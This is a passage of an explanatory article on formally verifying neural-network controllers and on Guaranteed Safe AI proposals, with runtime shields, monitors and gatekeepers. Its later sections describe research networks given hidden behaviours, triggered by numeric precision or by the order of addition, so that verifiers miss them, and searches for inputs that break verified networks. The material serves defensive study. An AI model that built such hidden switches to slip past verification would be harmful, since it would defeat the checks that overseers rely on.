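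The team blames the training. In the simulator, the car ahead rarely brakes hard, the controlled car always has full braking power, and the starting positions seem to cover only a small part of the possible range, so the network had little opportunity to learn what to do in an emergency.

For a second network, they changed the simulator so that other cars often made emergency stops, and so that most runs started in states where a crash was avoidable. This network had only two layers of 16 neurons, to make it easier to verify. In 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, it did not crash once. Yet the verifier found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations from those produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car. (These numbers are higher than for the first network, but the two don't compare directly, because the second specification covered up to five cars.)

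This result is the study's best argument for verification. Most engineers would be satisfied with 1,000 runs without a crash, and without the verifier they might never have examined the starting positions that led to thousands of crashes.

### A shield that overrules the network

A network that fails verification may still be usable if something stops its unsafe actions. The formula that ModelPlex derives from the envelope can serve as a check while the car is driving. Prebet and colleagues tried two versions on the first highway network:

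- A *monitor* checks the network's chosen action and replaces it with a fallback, here braking, if the envelope does not permit it.
- A *shield* removes the actions that the envelope forbids, then takes whichever remaining action the network rates highest.

The shield interferes less, because a network's next choice may be safe. In the test, the front car made emergency stops and the controlled car had only its guaranteed minimum braking power. The network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With either the monitor or the shield, it never crashed, and its average driving score rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

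All these runs started in states from which the car could still avoid a crash, and a shield can't prevent a crash if the car is already too close. The shield also needs correct measurements. If an estimator overstated the gap at night, both the shield and the network would use the wrong distance. The monitor was an ordinary Python program, without the proof of correct compilation that the method normally includes.

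The envelope's guarantee also depends on the model, so the shield in its original form intervenes only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off most of the time. The team relaxed the rule so that the shield checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They had to adjust this check too, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The absence of crashes is therefore good evidence that the shield works in this simulator, but the theorem doesn't fully explain it.

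### When the model and the simulator disagree

According to the theorem, a car within the invariant can always avoid a crash by braking. But in simulations from the second network's counterexamples, 221 cars crashed even when the team made them brake fully, so either the proof or the simulator had to be wrong.

The simulator caused the impossible crashes. It computes motion in small time steps and treats the speed as constant within each step, which overstates the distance a braking car travels. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs exactly 40 m to stop, but a simulation with ten steps a second that uses the speed at the start of each step gives 41 m. That extra metre can produce a collision that the equations exclude. With 100 steps a second, the error shrinks to 10 cm, and the impossible crashes disappeared from the team's simulations too. In almost all cases, the crash that the network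 caused remained.

Here the formal model was more accurate than the simulation, which shows that a simulator whose output looks like traffic is not necessarily closer to reality. But the reverse could easily have been true. Prebet and colleagues always treated their model as correct and the simulator as mistaken, and they admit that this will not always be justified. In this case they could justify it with a written specification. They ask whether, without one, they should have changed the network's actions to fit the model or built a new model to fit the actions.

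Neither the model nor the simulator has been compared with a real car. The constants for braking power and reaction time come from the case study, and a manufacturer would have to measure them for each vehicle, on wet roads and with old tyres. A cautious manufacturer can choose a low guaranteed minimum braking power so that the proof covers more real situations, but the car then has to leave longer gaps in traffic, which other drivers will tend to fill.

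### From the network to the code that runs it

All these proofs concern the learned function. In a car, a program loads the weights, prepares the inputs, runs the network and passes on the result, and any of these steps can contain a bug. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoSaFe, a framework that verifies controllers as they appear in code. It covers adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, two common driver assistance functions.

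The engineers first write down the safety requirements, the range of conditions in which the car should operate, and a model of its motion. From these they compute a *control invariant set*, a set of states from which some permitted control action can always keep the car in the set. It has the same role as the condition v² ≤ 2·B·d for braking. To verify a controller, they only need to show that a single run of its code, started anywhere in the set, keeps the car in the set. Earlier methods that followed the code over many steps became exponentially slower as the number of steps grew.

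For conventional controllers, a bounded model checker explores the possible executions of the code. It could not handle neural controllers alone, so Nenchev and colleagues use it to analyse the surrounding program, including the code that loads and runs the network, and use a dedicated verifier such as Marabou to analyse the network itself. They applied this framework to seven types of controller, some conventional and some neural, and report that each verification took minutes on a standard workstation.

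Cruise control and lane keeping also depend on each other, which complicates proving each one separately. On a curve with a radius of 200 m, a car at speed v has a sideways acceleration of v²/200. If the lane-keeping controller can handle at most 3 m/s², it can keep the car in its lane only up to about 24.5 m/s, and it has no control over the speed. Nenchev and colleagues handle this with contracts, in which the cruise control guarantees a speed limit on the curve, the lane keeping assumes that limit, and each controller's proof may rely on the other's guarantees.

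This brings the proof closer to the program in the car than the highway study does. The proof still assumes that the model of the car's motion and the numbers in the contracts are right. If the road is wet and the tyres lose their grip at 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the car can leave its lane at any speed above 20 m/s, even though both controllers satisfy their contracts.

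## Advanced AI: proofs that depend on a model of the world

The collision avoidance proofs relied on a few equations of motion, with constants that engineers can measure. Some researchers want similar proofs for much more capable AI systems, such as those that design medicines or run a power grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) is the best-known proposal. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who worked on the original ACAS Xu proofs. It is a position paper that sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

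They argue against relying on tests because testers miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### The three parts of the guarantee

A "guaranteed safe" AI system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. It is an environment model, but it may have to include people, living cells or an economy.
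- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, a verifier can only prove relations between a system's inputs and outputs, such as "a ≤ −2 whenever the gap is at most 20 m". Such proofs don't cover what happens after the output, which usually determines whether anyone is harmed.

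Formally, the world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI observes. If the probabilities are known, the set contains just one distribution. A larger set allows for cases where nobody knows the right probabilities. For a world model M and a specification S, the guarantee has one of two forms:

for every behaviour w that M allows: the system meets S in w

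for every probability distribution P that M allows: P(the system violates S) ≤ p

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples, which differ enormously in difficulty. These are four of them:

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translate code from C to Rust | The new program is equivalent to the old one and lacks certain security flaws | Limits on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do |
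| Drive a car | Rules for safe and lawful driving | The car's other parts, the road, the weather, other road users |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins | How molecular structure relates to disease |
| Stabilise the climate | The climate stays stable and the ecosystem healthy | How the climate responds to interventions |

### How a proof survives a missing mechanism

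In this invented example, an AI system plans doses of a medicine. Each dose adds 40 units to the patient's blood, the doses are six hours apart, and the level must never exceed 100. According to the world model, the patient starts with none of the medicine and the body removes half of what is there every six hours.

The level after the first dose is 40. If the level is at most 80 after one dose, then six hours later it is at most 40, and after the next dose it is at most 80. The level therefore never exceeds 80, however long the treatment lasts, and the verifier returns "proved".

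Now suppose the patient also takes a second medicine, which slows removal of the first so that the body clears only a third of it every six hours. The levels after the first five doses are 40, 66.7, 84.4, 96.3 and 104.2. The fifth dose takes the level over the limit, and further doses bring the peak close to 120.

The argument for treating this patient had three steps:

1. In every behaviour that the world model allows, the level stays at or below 100.
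2. This patient's body behaves in one of those ways.
3. Therefore this patient's level stays at or below 100.

Step 1, the theorem, is still true. Step 2, which the verifier never examined, is false because the model leaves out the interaction between the two medicines. Step 3 therefore has no support, though it can still be true in some cases. For example, a patient who stops after four doses never exceeds 100, but the proof gave no reason to expect that.

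A probabilistic guarantee has the same weakness. Replying to a critic, Martinez Suñe correctly points out that the proposal doesn't rely on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself be about probabilities. But those probabilities come from the world model. If, in the model, one patient in 1,000 takes the second medicine, the verifier can prove that at most 0.1% of patients will exceed the limit. On a ward where one in ten takes it, the true figure could be 10%.

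Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the model weaken a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that takes one step per second, an ε of one in 10,000 gives a lower bound of 70% after an hour and 37% after less than three hours. To keep the bound above 99% for a year, ε would have to be below about one in three billion. Somebody has to justify that number with evidence about the world, and it is hard to see what evidence would be enough for anything involving people.

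### Biology, people and missing measurements

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson accepts that formal verification works well on software. Engineers used it to check the onboard software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. But that proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

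His main objection is that nobody has adequate models of the things that matter most. To predict how a new virus affects people, he argues, one would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading research team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, choosing an artificially simple cell to make this feasible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

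Even a perfect model needs the initial state of the world as an input. In the dosing example, a patient who arrives with 70 units already in the blood reaches 110 after the first dose. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring such facts from data and treating the uncertainty cautiously. Dickson replies that collecting the data is often the hardest part of modelling. He cites a Google project that spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

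A proof can cover an unlimited time without a full simulation, although Dickson says that simulation is the only way. Like the proof for the cruise control envelope, the dosing proof used an invariant (the level never exceeds 80) and no simulation. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, gives the example of a weight on a spring in a comment on Dickson's article. Its total energy never changes, which limits its motion for all time. But somebody has to find a simple fact of this kind, and another reader doubted that any exists for something as complicated as a mind.

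Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can only carry out a complicated and dangerous plan if it can predict the world reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This argument seems unconvincing because the system's knowledge might be spread over billions of weights, where no expert can check it. A proof of safety must also rule out every plan that would work, while an attacker needs only one.

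They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them explicitly. A pharmacist who reads the dosing model can ask what happens to patients on other medicines, but nobody can question an assumption that is hidden in a test procedure.

### Conservative models and narrow domains

Engineers can make a model more cautious without making it more detailed. The position paper recommends a world model that allows more behaviours than can occur, so that a proof covers the real behaviour even if nobody knows which one it is. To model human behaviour, engineers could list a range of possible actions and require the verifier to check every one, without predicting which the person will choose.

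In the dosing example, a cautious model could allow the body to remove anything from a quarter to a half of the medicine every six hours, which covers the patient who removes it more slowly. But if only a quarter is removed between doses, the peak approaches four times the dose, so the largest dose that can be proved safe is 25 units. At that dose, the level in an ordinary patient swings between about 25 and 50. If the medicine works only above 30, the ordinary patient gets too little some of the time, and any fixed dose large enough to prevent this can't be proved safe for the slower patient.

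Conservative models work well in the highway proof because physics limits how hard the car ahead can brake. Their main difficulty is that there is no comparable limit on what a person might do after reading a chatbot's message. If the model allows every reaction, it includes harmful ones, so the verifier has to reject every message. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and other critics, asked how anyone would construct a sound conservative model of human psychology. The position paper suggests listing possible behaviours, but this doesn't answer the question.

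The other option is to prove something narrower. A reader of Dickson's article accused him of attacking a straw man, since the position paper mentions DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine would need a list of forbidden sequences and hardly any modelling of biology. The objection is only partly fair, because the paper's longer example in the table above covers any sequence that could help to produce a pathogen, and Dickson's doubts about that example seem justified. A proof based on a list also doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

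Omohundro's favourite comparison is with bridges. Engineers have precise rules for building them and know where those rules apply. He would write the rules in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and have an AI system prove that each of its designs follows them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

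This argument works well for bridges. The theorem would be that the design follows the rules, and people trust the rules because of long experience with bridges, including ones that collapsed. Nobody has comparable experience with engineered viruses or with AI systems that outsmart their users, and gaining it through failures would do terrible harm.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. Part of the argument is an unfinished proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. That result alone would not rule out much in practice, since verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard and verifiers still solve many instances.

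### When the world changes after the proof

A model that is accurate when the proof is done can also become inaccurate later. For example, the patient may start the second medicine in the third week. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The researchers also expect powerful AI itself to create unfamiliar situations.

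Machines also change, and Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a proof about a DNA synthesis machine describes the one they bought, with no manufacturing defects or hidden modifications. He thinks such proofs would require continuous physical inspections. A user of an online chatbot has no way to check which system is responding.

The proposal addresses this by checking observations against the world model while the system runs. If they stop matching, a monitor disables the AI system. Where switching it off would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a trustworthy backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state.

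This would work well for the patient. The original model predicts 20 units in the blood just before the second dose, but a test would find 26.7, leaving the hospital 18 hours to change the plan before the fifth dose. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before continuing. The hospital could use the cautious model to prove a three-dose plan safe, because three doses of 40 units never take the level above 92.5, even if the body removes only a quarter between doses. It could then test the patient's blood and verify the next plan.

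In a comment on the reply to critics, one critic wrote that monitoring was an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed". But the guarantee holds only if the model of the world is accurate, and monitoring is useful because it tests whether that condition is met.

A harder problem is that monitoring may not reveal a modelling error in time. Monitoring helps the patient because the medicine builds up slowly, a blood test measures the right quantity, and skipping a dose is safe. But if a DNA synthesis machine has already delivered a dangerous sequence, it will be far too late by the time an outbreak shows that the model was wrong. The backup also needs its own proof and model. Skipping doses isn't safe for a patient who becomes seriously ill without the medicine, and a model that leaves this out will support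 the wrong backup.

### Proofs about outputs and proofs about weights

A proof about a network's weights, like those for ACAS Xu, covers a whole set of inputs. Current methods cannot produce such proofs for the largest AI systems, which are far bigger than any network in the verification competition.

The guaranteed safe approach also allows proofs about a single output, such as a plan or a piece of code. The dosing proof, for example, was about the plan "40 units every six hours" and would have been the same if a doctor had written it. The AI system can therefore be of any size, and nobody has to understand or trust it. It produces the plan together with a proof, and a much simpler program checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say this checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. Omohundro wants infrastructure to reject any request from an AI system that doesn't come with a proof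 that it follows the rules.

A proof about one plan doesn't cover the next, so each plan must be checked, and a fallback must take over when none passes. Checking outputs also doesn't fix a bad world model, because the proof still relies on that model to predict the plan's consequences.

Proofs are easiest to apply to code, because a programming language has exact rules and the specification can often be about the program alone. One reader of Dickson's article likes the idea of code that comes with a proof that it behaves as specified. But the reader says that proving a program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database server would require a model of that server and of every other system the program might contact.

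Max Tegmark describes another route in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn the algorithm it had learned into Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The proof covers the extracted algorithm, so anyone who wants its guarantee has to run that code instead of the network. Tegmark calls it a toy example. Nobody knows whether the abilities of a large language model could be written as a program that people could verify.

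### What the Safeguarded AI programme has done

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the position paper's lead author, designed and directed the programme. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, has since taken over.

The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare proposals. A single winner would then receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning.

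Nine other teams began work on applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes two of their projects. One is to use many AI agents that make local decisions to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Grid operators have not adopted this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The other uses PRISM, a verifier for probabilistic models, to evaluate AI systems that manage business processes.

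ARIA then cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now thought general models would soon acquire most of the abilities the winner was supposed to develop. He added that the programme would probably have selected no winner anyway.

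ARIA later also dropped the second phase of the physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It explains in its programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely too. These two points matter more than the budget changes because a gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't get equally powerful AI without one, and no proof about the gatekeeper can ensure that.

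The £18 million now pays for tools that let AI agents write and check formal models, software and proofs. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, as even Dickson expected. He doubted that they would soon help much with the models and specifications, and Ammann partly accepts this in her plan. As AI systems do more of the proving, she expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme aims to help people examine these. She also treats Dickson's question of whether a proof describes the machine in front of the buyer as an open problem.

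The results so far are modest. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled their processes mathematically and identified promising uses of AI. It is now working with companies to build and test these applications. Neither ARIA's overview nor Ammann's thesis describes an AI system that runs a physical process under a quantitative guarantee. The programme continues until the end of 2027, and the first application projects were not meant to produce finished products.

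The new direction has better evidence behind it, though that evidence predates the programme and comes from software without AI. In HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The obstacle was the labour of writing proofs, which rises steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI can do most of it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA is now inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack that software. ARIA has not yet announced whom it will fund.

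Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software too, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. When a reader pressed Omohundro, he said his own focus was protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. The reader answered that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

Cybersecurity suits formal proofs much better than biology does, because both sides of a connection are programs with exact rules. But a security proof still needs a world model, in the form of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Suppose a verifier proves that a firewall admits only messages signed with a valid key, and the engineers conclude that only authorised staff can get through. If an attacker steals a key from an employee's laptop, the firewall will admit the attacker's messages without violating the theorem.

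## Rounding and quantization: the deployed network differs from the verified one

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the deployed network is a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Sometimes its output for the same input even changes from one run to the next, which means it isn't a single function.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in *floating point*, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format, the usual default for neural networks, has 24 significant digits, and the 64-bit format has 53. After each operation, the processor normally rounds the exact result to the nearest number the format can represent.

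The gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. Just above 2⁵³, which is about nine quadrillion, 64-bit numbers are 2 apart. The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties takes it down to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, a computer therefore gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0
2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

Rounding removes the 1 from the first sum before the subtraction, but in the second sum the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. The result also depends on the precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

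A single neuron may add hundreds of products, and the order of addition depends on the computer. An ordinary processor may add them from left to right. A graphics processor splits the sum into parts, adds up each part at the same time and then combines the results. How it splits the sum can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together. Some programs combine the parts in whatever order they finish, so two runs on the same machine can give different results.

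Rounding also affects the braking network, because 0.1 has no exact binary form. The nearest 32-bit number is slightly larger, about 0.1000000015. At a gap of 20 m the output is still −2, and the property "a ≤ −2 whenever the gap is at most 20 m" remains true. In the standard 16-bit format, the nearest number is slightly smaller, about 0.09998. If a processor stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, the output at 20 m is about −1.9995, which breaks the property, although no driver would notice the difference. If the processor also rounds the product to 16 bits, the output happens to be exactly −2 again, and the property holds.

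### Searching for inputs that break a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that someone can find such failures deliberately. They trained two small image classifiers to resist pixel changes, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The verifier MIPVerify proved the digit network robust for about 95% of test pictures at a radius of 0.1, and the photograph network for about 45% at a radius of 2/255.

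Their search had three steps:

1. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just prove robustness around it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the picture within the ball that came closest to getting a different label.
3. They changed small patches of that picture at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time. They kept each change that brought the network closer to a wrong label, and never left the ball.

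They tried this on 32 pictures from each dataset with five ways of computing a convolution, all available in the PyTorch library. In 82 of the 320 cases, the search found a picture with a different label, although the verifier had reported a proof that none existed. All five implementations failed at least a few times. The worst, a GPU version of the Winograd algorithm, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. It is faster than the others but accumulates more rounding error.

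The search targeted places where the proof barely held, so these are not failure rates for ordinary pictures. In the hardest case it solved, the correct label's score was only 0.00032 above the runner-up's before the random changes began. Numerical errors in the verifier's solver may also have contributed to some of the wrong verdicts.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better because its looser bounds leave some room for error. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened versions. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to mislead CROWN, and found wrong labels for that network too in all five implementations.

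### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes f(x), the exact output of a network for the input x, from r(x), the set of all outputs that a particular computer produces for x with nonzero probability. On a computer that always adds in the same order, r(x) contains a single output, which usually differs from f(x).

In the terms of the earlier sections, with X as the covered inputs and Y as the allowed outputs, the two properties are:

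exact: for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y
deployed: for every x in X that the computer can store, every output in r(x) lies in Y

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if it returns "proved" only when the exact property is true, and *practically sound* if it does so only when the deployed property is true.

Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. In interval arithmetic, they round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the range always contains the exact result, which makes them theoretically sound. But the range may not contain the result another computer gets by adding the same numbers in a different order.

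Szász and colleagues prove this with the numbers 1, 1 and 2⁵³. If the verifier adds 1 + 1 and then 2⁵³, both steps are exact in 64-bit arithmetic, so its lower and upper limits are both 2⁵³ + 2. But if the deployed network starts with 2⁵³, each addition of 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, and the output is 2 below the verifier's lower limit.

If the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the deployed network, with the same precision and rounding rules, the range it computes always contains the network's output. This works on a simple, predictable computer whose engineers know the order. Otherwise the verifier has to allow for every possible order, and there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers.

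Szász and colleagues show that adding from the largest number to the smallest doesn't always give the lowest result. Their counterexample is the sum of 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25. Starting with the largest gives 2⁵³ + 6, because each 1.25 rounds up to 2, while starting with the smallest gives 2⁵³ + 4. They suspect that finding the lowest or highest possible result is NP-hard, but they haven't proved it. More advanced verifiers, which carry formulas through the layers, don't avoid the problem either, because for a plain sum of constants their method reduces to much the same interval calculation.

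### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Szász and colleagues tested whether this matters for existing tools by hiding a second behaviour in an MNIST classifier. They added neurons that sum constants whose total depends on the precision or the order of addition. Whatever the image, this total determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong labels. The altered networks labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in normal operation and 0.11% with the hidden behaviour active.

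The team ran the order-sensitive versions in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two types of processor and batches of one or ten pictures. They also ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test pictures.

| What activates the hidden behaviour | Environments in which it became active | Configurations that failed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen precision | Those with that precision | 10 of 10 |
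| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With PyTorch on a GPU, the easy version classified 0.11% of the digits correctly at a batch size of one and 98.11% at a batch size of ten.

The verifiers' perfect score on the easy version is not very reassuring, because the exact function misbehaves there too. In the two harder versions, the exact function gives the right labels, so a verdict of "proved" could be true of that function and still be useless to anyone running the network. Four configurations detected the harder version, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since their theorems show that these methods offer no guarantee.

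None of the eight environments activated the hardest version. The team argues that a verifier should detect it anyway, because nobody can list every order that a complicated computer might use. That is reasonable if the verifier must vet networks from strangers. But because no environment activated this version, the last row is weaker evidence of practical danger than the first, where running the network at another precision was enough.

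### How often ordinary rounding breaks a proof

The hidden behaviours are a worst case that someone has to design, and ordinary rounding has much milder effects. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the result of each operation by at most about six parts in 100 million, so it normally changes a label only if two labels were almost tied. It can change the label in other cases if large numbers nearly cancel, as in the sums above, or if later layers greatly magnify small differences.

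Neither Jia and Rinard nor Szász and colleagues measured how often rounding invalidates a proof when nobody has altered the network or searched for a bad input. Szász and colleagues cite work in which changing only the order of addition changed the labels that networks output, so a failure doesn't require neurons hidden in the network.

Manino and colleagues found a little evidence of this difference when they translated networks from the 2022 verification competition into 32-bit C code. Competing verifiers had found counterexamples to 208 of the properties. For two of these, about 1%, none of the counterexamples broke the property in the C code, so exact arithmetic had given a false alarm. The rate of false proofs could be higher or lower.

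A company that trains its own network and keeps it away from attackers can therefore treat 32-bit rounding as a small risk, though it should still bound that risk. The risk is greater for a company that downloads a network from the internet and accepts it because a verifier returned "proved". Jia and Rinard describe this situation, in which an attacker chooses the weights.

### Quantizing the braking network

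Rounding errors are much larger when engineers *quantize* a network, which they often do for phones, cars and other devices with little memory or power. They choose a step size, round each weight to a multiple of it and store the number of steps as an integer. The device can then run the network with integer arithmetic.

With steps of 1/64, the weight 0.1 is 6.4 steps, which rounds to 6. The braking network becomes

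a = −(6/64)·h1 − (6/64)·h2

At a gap of 20 m, h1 is 20 and h2 is zero, so a = −120/64 = −1.875. The proved property requires a to be −2 or below, so it no longer holds. Every gap from about 19.3 m to 20 m is now a counterexample.

Quantizing the weights slightly lowers the maximum speed from which the network can stop the car. If braking starts 40 m from a stationary obstacle, that speed falls from 14.1 m/s to about 13.7 m/s. A car approaching at 14 m/s would therefore stop in time with the original network but hit the obstacle at about 2.9 m/s with the quantized one.

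Smaller steps do not always help:

| Step | 0.1 becomes | Output at 20 m | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2/16 = 0.125 | −2.5 | true |
| 1/32 | 3/32 = 0.09375 | −1.875 | false |
| 1/64 | 6/64 = 0.09375 | −1.875 | false |
| 1/128 | 13/128 ≈ 0.1016 | −2.03 | true |
| 1/256 | 26/256 ≈ 0.1016 | −2.03 | true |
| 1/512 | 51/512 ≈ 0.0996 | −1.99 | false |

The rounding error shrinks on average from row to row, but not every time, and its direction changes. An engineer who verified the network with steps of 1/128 and then switched to 1/512 for extra accuracy would lose the guarantee.

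*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) reports the same irregularity in a real classifier, a network of 890 neurons trained on MNIST and quantized to between 6 and 10 bits. Some pictures were robust in the 7-bit network but not in the 9-bit and 10-bit ones.

They also measured how often a verdict about the original network was wrong for a quantized one. The property was robustness to changes of one or two shades of grey out of 256, and they compared verdicts on 244 pictures for which every verification run had finished.

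| Bits | Robust originally, but not when quantized | Robust when quantized, but not originally |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The middle column counts the dangerous cases, where a proof about the original network would be false for the network in the device. The 6-bit figure is less serious than it looks, because that network labelled only 73.4% of the pictures correctly even without an attack, and an ordinary test would have put engineers off using it. At 8 bits, a common choice, seven of the 244 pictures lost their guarantee while accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 92.2%.

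In another experiment, ordinary tests did not reveal the damage from quantization. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, then calculated the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students who differed only in gender. This difference was 15 points out of 100 at 10 bits and 21 points at 6 bits. The average error on the test data hardly changed and was slightly lower at 6 bits.

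### Leaving a margin

Engineers can prove a slightly stronger bound than they need, so that the required bound still holds after rounding. In the quantized braking network, weights are rounded to steps of 1/64, so each weight changes by at most 1/128. For gaps up to 20 m, h1 and h2 add up to at most 60, so the output changes by at most 60/128, or about 0.47. If the verifier proves a ≤ −2.47 for the exact network, then the quantized one satisfies a ≤ −2.

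The original braking network can't pass this test, because its output at 20 m is exactly −2, which leaves no margin. With weights of −0.125 it would pass, but the car would brake 25% harder at every gap below 40 m. Weights of −7/64 would be enough, since they give −2.19 at 20 m. The margin has to cover the worst possible rounding of both weights, even though the actual rounding may be harmless.

Jia and Rinard reject using a small margin chosen by guesswork to cover floating-point error, such as verifying robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Nothing guarantees that the numerical error is smaller than the margin, and an attacker who chooses the weights can magnify the error as much as they like.

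A calculated margin is better. Standard error analysis gives a limit that applies to every order of addition. If a computer adds n numbers, the result differs from the exact sum by at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For 500 numbers whose sizes add up to 100, the limit is about 0.003. For 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, it is just over 2, enough to cover the output that fell below the verifier's interval.

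This weakens the most pessimistic reading of Szász and colleagues' result. Finding the exact lowest and highest outputs may be impractically slow, but a cautious verifier only has to find a range that contains them. On networks with a hidden switch, that range would be so wide that the proof would correctly fail. The verifiers in their test evidently use ranges that are too narrow, because all of them missed the hardest version.

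However, each layer's errors enter the next, so the margin can become too large to be useful in a deep network. The margin also depends on the algorithm and the precision. Winograd convolution needs a different limit because it doesn't simply multiply and add, and switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic makes u thousands of times larger. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Researchers are still working on such limits. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), for example, deals with proofs that rely on a cap on how fast a network's output can change with its input.

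### Deploying in fixed point

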